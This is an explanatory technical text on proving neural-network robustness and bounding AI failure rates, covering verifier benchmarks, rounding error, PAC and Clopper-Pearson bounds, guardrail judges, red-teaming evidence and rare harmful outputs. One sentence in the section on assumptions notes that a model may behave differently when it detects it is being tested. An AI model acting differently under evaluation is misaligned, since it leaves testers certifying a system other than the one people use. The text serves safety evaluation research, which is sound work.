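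Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 because loosening the constraints changes the problem. For example, in the two-input network used earlier to explain interval bounds, the margin around (1, 1) first reaches zero at (1.5, 0.5), so a verifier can correctly prove robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4999999. But (1.5, 0.5) is only 10⁻⁷ outside that ball, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the inputs would allow it as a counterexample. One tool could return "unsat" and another "sat", and both would count as correct, just as a δ-complete solver may return either result near the limit.

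Under the new rule, the organisers check a counterexample as follows:

1. The input must lie within the original limits, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software.
3. If the output violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" loses points.
4. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". It earns full points but does not count against tools that answered "unsat".

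The new tolerance is a hundred times as large as the 2025 one, but it does less harm because it can no longer overturn a proof. Two contradictory answers can still both earn full points, though the results now show which one depended on the tolerance.

The rule cannot settle cases very close to the limit, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, because the organisers' own run also rounds. Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is 10⁻⁹. A proof of robustness is then correct, but the official run might round the margin down to zero. The organisers would accept that point as an exact counterexample, and the tool that gave the proof would lose 150 points. Another version of the software might produce the opposite verdict. Fixing the versions makes the result repeatable, but it still applies only to that setup, so a carmaker would have to repeat the check on the car's own processor and software.

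### Tests with known answers

The competition can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test verifiers on problems with known answers.

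SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers produce false proofs. It has 26 small networks and 206 problems with a known counterexample that strong automated attacks fail to find, so any claim of proof on these problems is wrong. It also includes problems without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every answer is the same. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers in seven configurations, with 100 seconds per problem, and three of the four produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced 10 in their worst configuration, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none, but neither could handle the transformer networks, on which the 2023 version of Marabou made 19 of its errors.

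Zhou and colleagues did not trace any of these errors to a numerical tolerance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the same software library. Its code treated the small windows over which some networks average their values as if they always sat exactly side by side, and it gave wrong bounds when they did not. The library's developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver. Because a majority vote can count the same bug twice when verifiers share a library, agreement between them can be poor evidence that a result is correct.

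VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues released in May 2026, tests mainly for false alarms. Its 225 problems all involve networks that are robust at the stated radius, so any verdict of "not robust" is wrong. Five verifiers, each allowed up to 600 seconds per problem, made this error in eight of 1,125 runs. Marabou made it five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT never did. Another 765 runs ended in a correct proof, and the rest timed out or failed because the verifier did not support the network.

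Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong verdicts to numerical tolerances. For instance, several verifiers gave false alarms when the radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network was robust. These errors are on the side of caution and occur where the margin is almost zero.

In a separate test, the team set the radius slightly too large, so that the correct answer was "not robust", but one popular verifier answered "robust" because of a bug. A digit classifier can give an image any of nine wrong labels, and a verifier has to rule out all nine. This one could return the result for the last label it checked and ignore the others. If the classifier could be made to label an image as a 3 but not as a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it could report that the image was safe. The developers have fixed this bug too. In both benchmarks, every false proof with a known cause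 came from an ordinary programming error.

The answer key itself depends on a tolerance for 22 of the 225 problems. Troxell and colleagues confirmed robustness for these with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, and they discarded any problem whose squared margin fell below 10⁻⁶ at any point searched. Such a search can miss a failure, so these 22 labels are less certain than the rest. None of the eight wrong verdicts involved them.

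### Adding rounding error to the bound

The most direct remedy is to include the rounding in the proof. An ordinary Lipschitz certificate requires the margin at x to be larger than Kε, where K is the Lipschitz constant. Murray's method requires

f(x) > Kε + E,

where E limits how much rounding can distort the comparison, both at x and at every other input in the ball. A larger K could not do the same job, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

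The extra term makes the test harder to pass. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray could certify in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and replaced some worst-case estimates of the rounding error with measurements.

| Images and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
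| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the certificates disappear. This happens because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and CIFAR-10 inputs are up to 207 times as large as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten letters and digits. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same design and loses only about one percentage point.

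In double precision, accounting for rounding doesn't reduce the number of inputs the method certifies, but in half precision the method certifies none. This is a serious limitation because many large networks run in half precision or lower to save memory and time. The method also covers only fairly simple networks so far. But it takes only milliseconds per input, and it rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

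Other verifiers that account for rounding can lose far more certifications. GPUPoly correctly labelled and certified 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images when Murray left out the network's rounding, but only 0.02% with its own single-precision analysis. Most leading tools avoid this loss by assuming exact arithmetic. According to Murray, these include α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, CORA, NNV and nnenum.

### Verifying the certifier

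A bound that accounts for rounding can still be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions, so it cannot round a Lipschitz constant to 0. The proof also rules out the two bugs in the earlier program.

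Despite its strictness, the verified program certified 95.74% of test digits, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. Its main drawback is the time needed to compute the Lipschitz constants, which was 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. This computation is necessary only once per network, and each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program also works only on networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each unit.

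The verified certifier's proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray found that it issued false certificates even though its code was verified. For Murray's newer program, a proof checker has confirmed the underlying theory, including the treatment of rounding, but not the Python code that issues the certificates. The newer program is much faster and computes the Lipschitz constants for the CIFAR-10 network in about 20 seconds. A fully verified version remains future work.

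### Changing the arithmetic

Engineers can also have the network calculate with fixed-point numbers, which are all multiples of the same small step, much as prices are multiples of one cent. Adding them is exact in any order, as long as the total stays within range. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error is never more than one step. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold for the running network.

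The drawback of fixed-point arithmetic is a narrower range. With 16 bits and a step of 1/256, for example, numbers can run only from −128 to just under 128. A smaller step would give more precision but an even narrower range. Engineers therefore have to check that the converted network is still accurate enough. They also have to prove the property for the converted network, because a proof for the original does not automatically carry over.

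### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an "unsat" answer usually comes with nothing to check. Some verifiers now write out a proof of "unsat" that a separate, simpler program can confirm, as dReal does. Kaulen and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

An independent checker could catch a mistake like the one in the shared library if it does not use that library. But developers have to build proof production into each verifier separately. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods work only with a particular verifier and cannot test the many others. Writing and checking the proofs also adds computing time. And if the proof is about exact arithmetic, the checker can confirm every step without detecting that the car's computer rounds a small positive margin down to zero.

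## Probably approximately correct bounds on the failure rate

A proof about every case requires a mathematical description of the system, and most verifiers can handle only small networks. No such description is needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the braking car fails in at most 1 run in 1,000. The manufacturer only has to run the car in randomly chosen traffic and count the failures, and the same method works for language models of any size.

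### Two tolerances in one statement

Such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let r be the car's true, unknown failure rate in everyday traffic. The manufacturer chooses a tolerated failure rate p and an error probability α, runs the tests, and issues a certificate if the results are good enough. The guarantee is PAC if every car with r above p has at most probability α of being certified. "Approximately" refers to p, because a certified car may still fail sometimes, and "probably" refers to α, because a car with r above p may pass the tests by luck.

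The probability α describes the draw of the test runs, though it is easy to mistake for r, the rate at which the car fails in traffic. A car that fails in 1 run in 10,000 still fails at that rate, not in 1 run in 20, after its maker has certified it with α = 0.05.

The share of certificates that are false can be much larger than α. Suppose α is 5% and every car a manufacturer tests has a failure rate above p. At most about 5% of the cars will get a certificate, but all of those certificates will be false. To know how likely a particular certificate is to be true, we also need to know how common bad cars were before testing.

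### The zero-failure rule

The simplest PAC procedure issues a certificate only if every test succeeds. The number of tests it needs follows from a short calculation:

1. A system with failure rate r passes one random test with probability 1 − r.
2. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ.
3. If r is above p, this is less than (1 − p)ⁿ.
4. So the chance of certifying a bad system is at most α as long as (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

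Solving for n gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the manufacturer needs 2,995 clean tests. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p at 95% confidence.

| Tolerated failure rate p | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

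Raising confidence by cutting α from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more tests, but guaranteeing a tenfold lower failure rate p takes ten times as many.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight common test suites for language models. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% if no output is harmful. The largest has 2,100, too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that these suites are useful for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

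### When some tests fail

A single failure does not have to end the process. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound for any number of failures. If k of n tests fail, the bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly α:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0, this becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = α, the zero-failure rule again. One failure in 2,995 tests raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. To get back to 0.1%, the manufacturer needs a larger sample:

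| Failures | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% (nearest hundred) | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.06% |

If the observed rate is 0.08%, about 70,000 tests are needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes about 45 runs if none fail, but the number grows quickly as the observed rate approaches 5%.

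(Many papers give a two-sided interval, with a lower bound as well. Each side then gets α/2, which makes the upper bound slightly higher.)

### Choosing after seeing the results

These numbers hold only if the tester chose the system and the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems that each fail in 0.2% of cases, twice the limit. Each candidate has only a 0.25% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, but on average two or three of the 1,000 will do so. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The developer could then pick a passing candidate and quote 95% confidence that it meets the limit, even though none of the candidates does.

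The union bound corrects for this. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the developer can allow each candidate an error probability of α/1,000, or 0.00005. The zero-failure rule then requires 9,899 clean tests instead of 2,995. The developer can run every candidate on the same 9,899 test cases, because the union bound holds however their results are related. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about 693 tests.

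A developer can often run fewer tests overall by choosing the winner with one set of tests and then running 2,995 fresh tests on the winner alone. But if the winner fails and the developer moves on to the runner-up, the runner-up counts as another candidate.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use the union bound to choose instructions for a guardrail, a language model that blocks malicious requests to another system. They generate a fixed pool of instructions and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of attacks that each one misses, dividing the error probability by the size of the pool. Among the instructions whose bound is low enough, they pick the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

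Their other procedure writes new instructions in response to earlier results. Dividing by the number of candidates is no longer enough, because each result reveals something about the test set that the procedure can use when writing later instructions. Jawad and colleagues put a filter between the search and the test set that releases only limited information, often just that a check succeeded, and stops the search once the allowance for errors runs out.

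Deciding when to stop is also a form of selection. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 2,995 clean tests in a row. For a car that fails in 0.2% of runs, this takes about 200,000 runs on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session with an AI agent will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, and this bound stays valid no matter when they stop testing.

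The method works like a gambler who bets, session by session, that the failure rate is below the limit. If the rate is at or above the limit, the bets do not make money on average, so the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20. Testing stops when the gambler reaches that amount, which gives α = 0.05.

### Harmful output from a fixed prompt

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It gives a Clopper-Pearson interval, computed from sampled answers, and a lower bound with no sampling error.

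The lower bound is calculated from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. All possible answers form a tree, and the probability of reaching any point in it is the product of the probabilities along the way. When the search finds a partial answer that is already harmful, it adds that partial answer's whole probability to the total, because every continuation counts as harmful too. Any harmful answers the search misses can only make the true probability higher than this total. The search follows patterns in the model's internal activity that often accompany harmful text. If those patterns are a poor guide, the bound is weak but still correct.

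The table shows results for two Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, at the most random setting in the experiments. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens in total.

| Request | Model | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients for an explosive | 3 billion | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ingredients for an explosive | 8 billion | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
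| Tools for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 8 billion | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Ways to rob a bank | 8 billion | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the top row, the harm probability is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20. The lower bound proves that harmful answers are possible, which sampling did not reveal. It cannot show that the model is safe, and a value like 10⁻¹⁷ has no practical importance. When harmful answers are common, as in the bank example, sampling gives a far better lower bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses *importance sampling*, drawing answers from a version of the model modified to be unsafe and reweighting the results to match the original. This produces useful estimates from few samples, but as Nazeri and colleagues point out, they come without a guarantee.

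Each of these bounds applies to one prompt, one model, one answer length and one set of sampling settings. Letting the larger model choose among the 20 most likely tokens instead of 10 raised its lower bound for the explosive request from 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The bounds also depend on the program that classifies answers as harmful. For most of the requests, this program checks for words on a short list, such as three chemical names or three software tools. For the bank request, the list includes "gun" and "fire", so the program would count a refusal that warned against guns as harmful and miss a detailed plan that avoided every listed word.

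### Language-model judges and PAC-Bayes bounds

Companies increasingly use language models as judges to classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often such a judge is wrong, and the bounds hold even when the developer trains and evaluates the judge on the same examples. Reusing the examples would normally be a severe case of choosing after seeing the results, because training selects one judge from an enormous number of possible ones.

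PAC-Bayes bounds pay for that selection with a version of the union bound that gives unequal shares to the candidates. In the simplest case, the developer fixes a code in advance that describes every possible judge as a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. A judge whose description takes b bits gets an error probability of α/2ᵇ. For any code of this kind, these shares add up to at most α. With no observed errors, the requirement is roughly

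n ≥ (ln(1/α) + b ln 2) / p.

Ten bits of description loosen the bound about as much as choosing among 1,000 candidates, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A judge with a short description therefore has a better guarantee than an equally accurate one with a long description.

Lamb and colleagues start from existing guardrail models and count only the bits that describe the adjustment made in training. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they compressed the numbers that define the adjustment into 80 bits. With a common adjustment method that changes many more numbers, the bound on the failure rate was always 100%, which guarantees nothing.

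The table gives their results for one judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, with 95% confidence. The measured error comes from separate test examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | Source of the responses | Guaranteed error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | Ten open-weight models | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | None (prompts only) | 26.5% | 14.3% |
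| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | Mistral-7B | 17.8% | 15.1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | Alpaca-7B | 16.9% | 16.2% |

An error here means the judge disagrees with the dataset's human or expert label. For Egida, that label is the majority vote of five people. The guarantee applies only to responses from the listed source, so the last row covers judging Alpaca-7B's answers to BeaverTails prompts, not a current model's answers to today's users.

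The error rate also doesn't separate false alarms from missed harms. If 10% of responses were harmful, a judge that approved everything would be wrong 10% of the time and would satisfy all four guarantees. A bound on the share of attacks missed, like the one in the guardrail study by Jawad and colleagues, rules out such a judge.

PAC-Bayes has a limited advantage over ordinary testing. When Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the two smaller datasets for testing, or about 1% of Aegis, the ordinary bounds became tighter than the PAC-Bayes ones. PAC-Bayes helps most when labelled examples are so scarce that developers can't spare any for testing.

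### Four assumptions and how they fail

All these calculations assume that testers draw cases from the conditions of use, that the tests are independent, that the judge of failure is correct and that the system does not change.

If the test cases differ from actual use, passing every test may be weak evidence of a low failure rate in use. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all failures come from a type of input that is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all of actual use. No number of passed tests then limits the failure rate in use. In a comparison with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, prompts from two safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The benchmarks' designers wanted them to resemble attacks rather than ordinary requests, so this difference is not a flaw, but failure rates on the benchmarks are not failure rates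 for ordinary use.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a confidence threshold set on one collection of questions against a different collection. Models answered only when their stated confidence was above the threshold, which was chosen to keep the error rate at or below 20%. With the same threshold, one model's error rate on the second collection was 50.6%.

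Tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose a suite contains 3,000 prompts, written as ten rewordings of each of 300 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike. A clean result then counts as only 300 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. When results within a group of related prompts are only partly correlated, a standard approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 1,580 independent tests. The braking car tests have the same problem if every run uses one vehicle with an unusually good sensor.

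The failure rate also depends on what counts as one test. Kaur discusses a report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which evaluators sampled five responses per prompt and 4 of 328 prompts led to a response they judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The published figures support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but they don't include the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

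If a judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate doubles, so 2,995 tests with no detected failures support a bound of only 0.2%. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, more tests do not help. Li and colleagues correct for an unreliable AI judge by having a more trustworthy source check some of its verdicts, chosen so that every true failure has some chance of being checked. In their experiment with coding agents, a procedure with perfect labels needed 3,045 sessions, all of them checked. One correction method reduced the checks to 896 but required 8,943 sessions. Another needed 6,291 sessions and 3,297 checks, more of both than the procedure with perfect labels.

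The certificate also lapses when the system changes. Lamb and colleagues include any change to the monitored model, its standing instructions, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts. If engineers repair the braking car after a failed test, the repaired car is a new system and the earlier clean runs no longer count. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, in which case the testers have certified a slightly different system from the one people use.

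Some methods add further assumptions. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, assume that a score computed from the model's word probabilities rarely takes extreme values. A statistical check rejected this assumption for about 15% of their combinations of model and dataset, and they used more cautious settings for those combinations. Their guarantee also covers only the questions that the model answers. At an error rate of 2%, the model answered 77% of the questions.

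### When one group bears all the failures

A PAC bound can hold while the system fails some people every time. Suppose the braking car never recognises a person in a wheelchair, and the obstacle is a wheelchair user in 1 run in 1,000. If the car has no other faults, its failure rate is 0.1%, exactly the tolerated rate. A second car might fail at random in 1 run in 1,000, whoever is in front of it. Both cars are equally likely to pass any number of random tests, but a wheelchair user is far safer in front of the second car.

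If wheelchair users appear in only 1 run in 10,000, a car that never recognises them has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Its certificate would be true, because the car's failure rate is 0.01%.

In general, if a group accounts for a share w of all runs, an overall rate of at most p guarantees the group only a rate of at most p/w:

| Group's share of runs | Highest failure rate in the group when the overall rate is 0.1% |
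|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

The Egida result allows an error rate of up to 36% across responses from ten models. If each model had written a tenth of the responses, the judge could be wrong about every response from three of them and still stay within that rate. Lamb and colleagues therefore warn that the certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any one model in it.

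The direct remedy is a separate bound for each group. With 20 groups and a total error probability of 5%, the union bound requires 5,989 clean tests per group, or about 120,000 in all. If a group appears in only 1 run in 1,000, the car would need about 6 million random runs to meet it 5,989 times, so the manufacturer has to set up tests for rare groups deliberately.

Group-wise bounds apply only to the groups that someone thought to list. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as "at night" or "in a wheelchair", produce 1,024 combinations, and bounding the failure rate for every combination would take about 10 million tests in total. Testers therefore have to decide which groups matter most.

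### Adversaries who search for failures

An average failure rate describes inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. The calculation behind the zero-failure rule also gives the chance that random attempts will find a failure. If a system fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, someone who tries 2,995 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding a failure. Attackers who learn from each attempt usually need fewer. If the system responds to an input the same way each time, the attacker can then repeat or publish the successful input, and the system will fail on it every time.

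The braking car with a blind spot just above 57.3 km/h has the same weakness. It rarely fails in ordinary traffic, but anyone who knows about the blind spot and can control the car's speed can make it fail every time.

Against such people, testers need to look for the worst case instead of an average. A robustness certificate does this with a proof that covers every input in its ball. For large language models, testers mostly rely on red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. If they find none, the zero-failure rule does not apply to the individual prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier ones. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred linked prompts as a single test.

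A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe one. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure then makes the odds that the model is acceptable nine times as high, because the campaign fails against 90% of acceptable models but only 10% of unsafe ones. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, though few developers report having done so. Even then, the result applies to attackers of similar skill and provides little evidence about methods invented later.

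### Allowing for a limited change in conditions

A bound can allow for a limited difference between the tests and the conditions of use. If no type of case is more than B times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most B times the rate in the tests. To guarantee 0.1% with B = 5, the manufacturer must show a rate of at most 0.02% in the tests, which takes about 15,000 runs without a failure.

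A limit on the overall difference is less useful. If testers know only that the conditions in testing and in use overlap by 99%, every case in the remaining 1% might fail, so a certified failure rate of 0.1% could become 1.1% in use.

Testers who choose the mix of test cases can correct exactly for how it differs from the mix in use. Li and colleagues weight each failure by how common that task is in use compared with in the tests. If testers run a rare task ten times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. This lets the car manufacturer run many tests with wheelchair users and still calculate a valid failure rate for all traffic.

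The method requires a known, finite bound B on the ratio of each task type's frequency in actual use to its frequency in testing. When testers select the tasks, they can calculate this ratio from their test plan and data on actual use. When volunteers try an early version instead, it is much harder to know how they differ from the public who will use the finished product. If the public makes a kind of request that the volunteers never make, no finite B is large enough.

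## From a tolerated failure rate to the harm it permits

The harm that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 permits depends on how often people use the system and what happens when it fails. Suppose an AI agent carries out a task in 100 steps, and each step fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others. All 100 steps succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the task goes wrong 9.5% of the time.

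### How small rates add up

For n independent uses with failure rate r, the chance of no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ and the average number of failures is nr. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model gets through its next n tasks without a failure, given a stated mix of tasks.

| Failure rate | Uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
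|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. When a million uses produce one failure on average, some batches of a million contain several failures and others contain none, so a failure is not certain. This mistake appears in a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which gives the chance of at least one harmful output as about 1 when it is 0.63.

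Even if failures at different steps are not independent, the union bound limits the chance of at least one failure in the 100-step task to 100 × 0.001, or 10%. By the same bound, a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per step is enough to keep the failure rate of the whole task at or below 1 in 1,000.

### What correlation changes

Correlation between failures changes how they are spread out, but not their average number. If all 100 steps of the task always fail together, the task goes wrong only 0.1% of the time, but each time all 100 steps fail. With a billion uses a year and a failure rate of 1 in a million, independent failures would number between about 940 and 1,060 in most years. If the failures instead all came from a shared fault that appears in one year out of 100 and causes 100,000 failures, the average would still be 1,000 a year, but a regulator who looked at ten years of records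 would probably see no failures.

Correlation between failures increases risk most in systems that rely on backups. If two obstacle detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 independently, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If 1% of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that makes both detectors miss, the joint rate rises to about 11 in a million.

Language models tend to fail in clusters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A single value accounted for 86% of failures in an example from a second model and 81% in an example from a third. Taking a majority vote over several answers removed random errors but not these,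 so asking the model again is a poor safeguard. Because failures cluster, Kim and colleagues could also estimate a failure rate with up to 156 times fewer model runs, by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures and reweighting the results.

### Numerical slack in a feedback loop

Numerical errors can also build up, and in a feedback loop they may grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose a car updates its estimate of the distance to an obstacle many times a second, starting from the previous estimate. A proof allows an error of up to δ in each update, and each update multiplies any existing error by a factor g. After n updates, the error can be as large as

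δ(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹).

With δ = 0.01 m, the result depends almost entirely on g:

| Factor g | Largest error after 10 updates | Largest error after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 1,378 m |

If each update removes a tenth of the existing error, the total never exceeds δ/(1 − g), or 0.1 m, however long the car drives. If each update instead increases the existing error by a tenth, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. A proof that one update is accurate to within a centimetre therefore guarantees little about a whole run unless the engineers also have a limit on g.

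### Estimating very small probabilities

Developers need to know a system's failure rate to work out how often it will fail in a billion uses, but random tests rarely reveal failures that are rare enough to matter only at that scale. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem whose answers they could check. They estimated how often three very small language models, given eight kinds of random text, would choose a particular word or symbol as the most likely continuation. They picked cases whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

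One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected for the bias this introduced. Another fitted a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and extrapolated into its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search methods did best overall.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test cases and found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often found no example and gave an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety assessment. The leading extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their new method was less biased, but it did worse than the extrapolation method when they penalised underestimates heavily.

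The method uses splitting, which estimates the chance of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a reply of more than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those produce more than 4,000. The chance of a reply longer than 4,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the tester generates new prompts similar to those that passed the previous one, so there are enough cases to count.

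Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often full-size commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. They needed as few as 200 model runs. Because the calculation requires a precisely defined source of prompts, they used a procedure that turns random numbers into strings of word fragments. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect from real users' prompts.

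### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's behavior over many queries by testing it on far fewer. They started from the fact that a model may refuse a request almost every time and still have a small chance of complying. In an example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

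Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities q₁ to qₙ, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast concentrates on them. It relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities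 of 0.2% and 1.7%. The worst query in the larger deployment would then work about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

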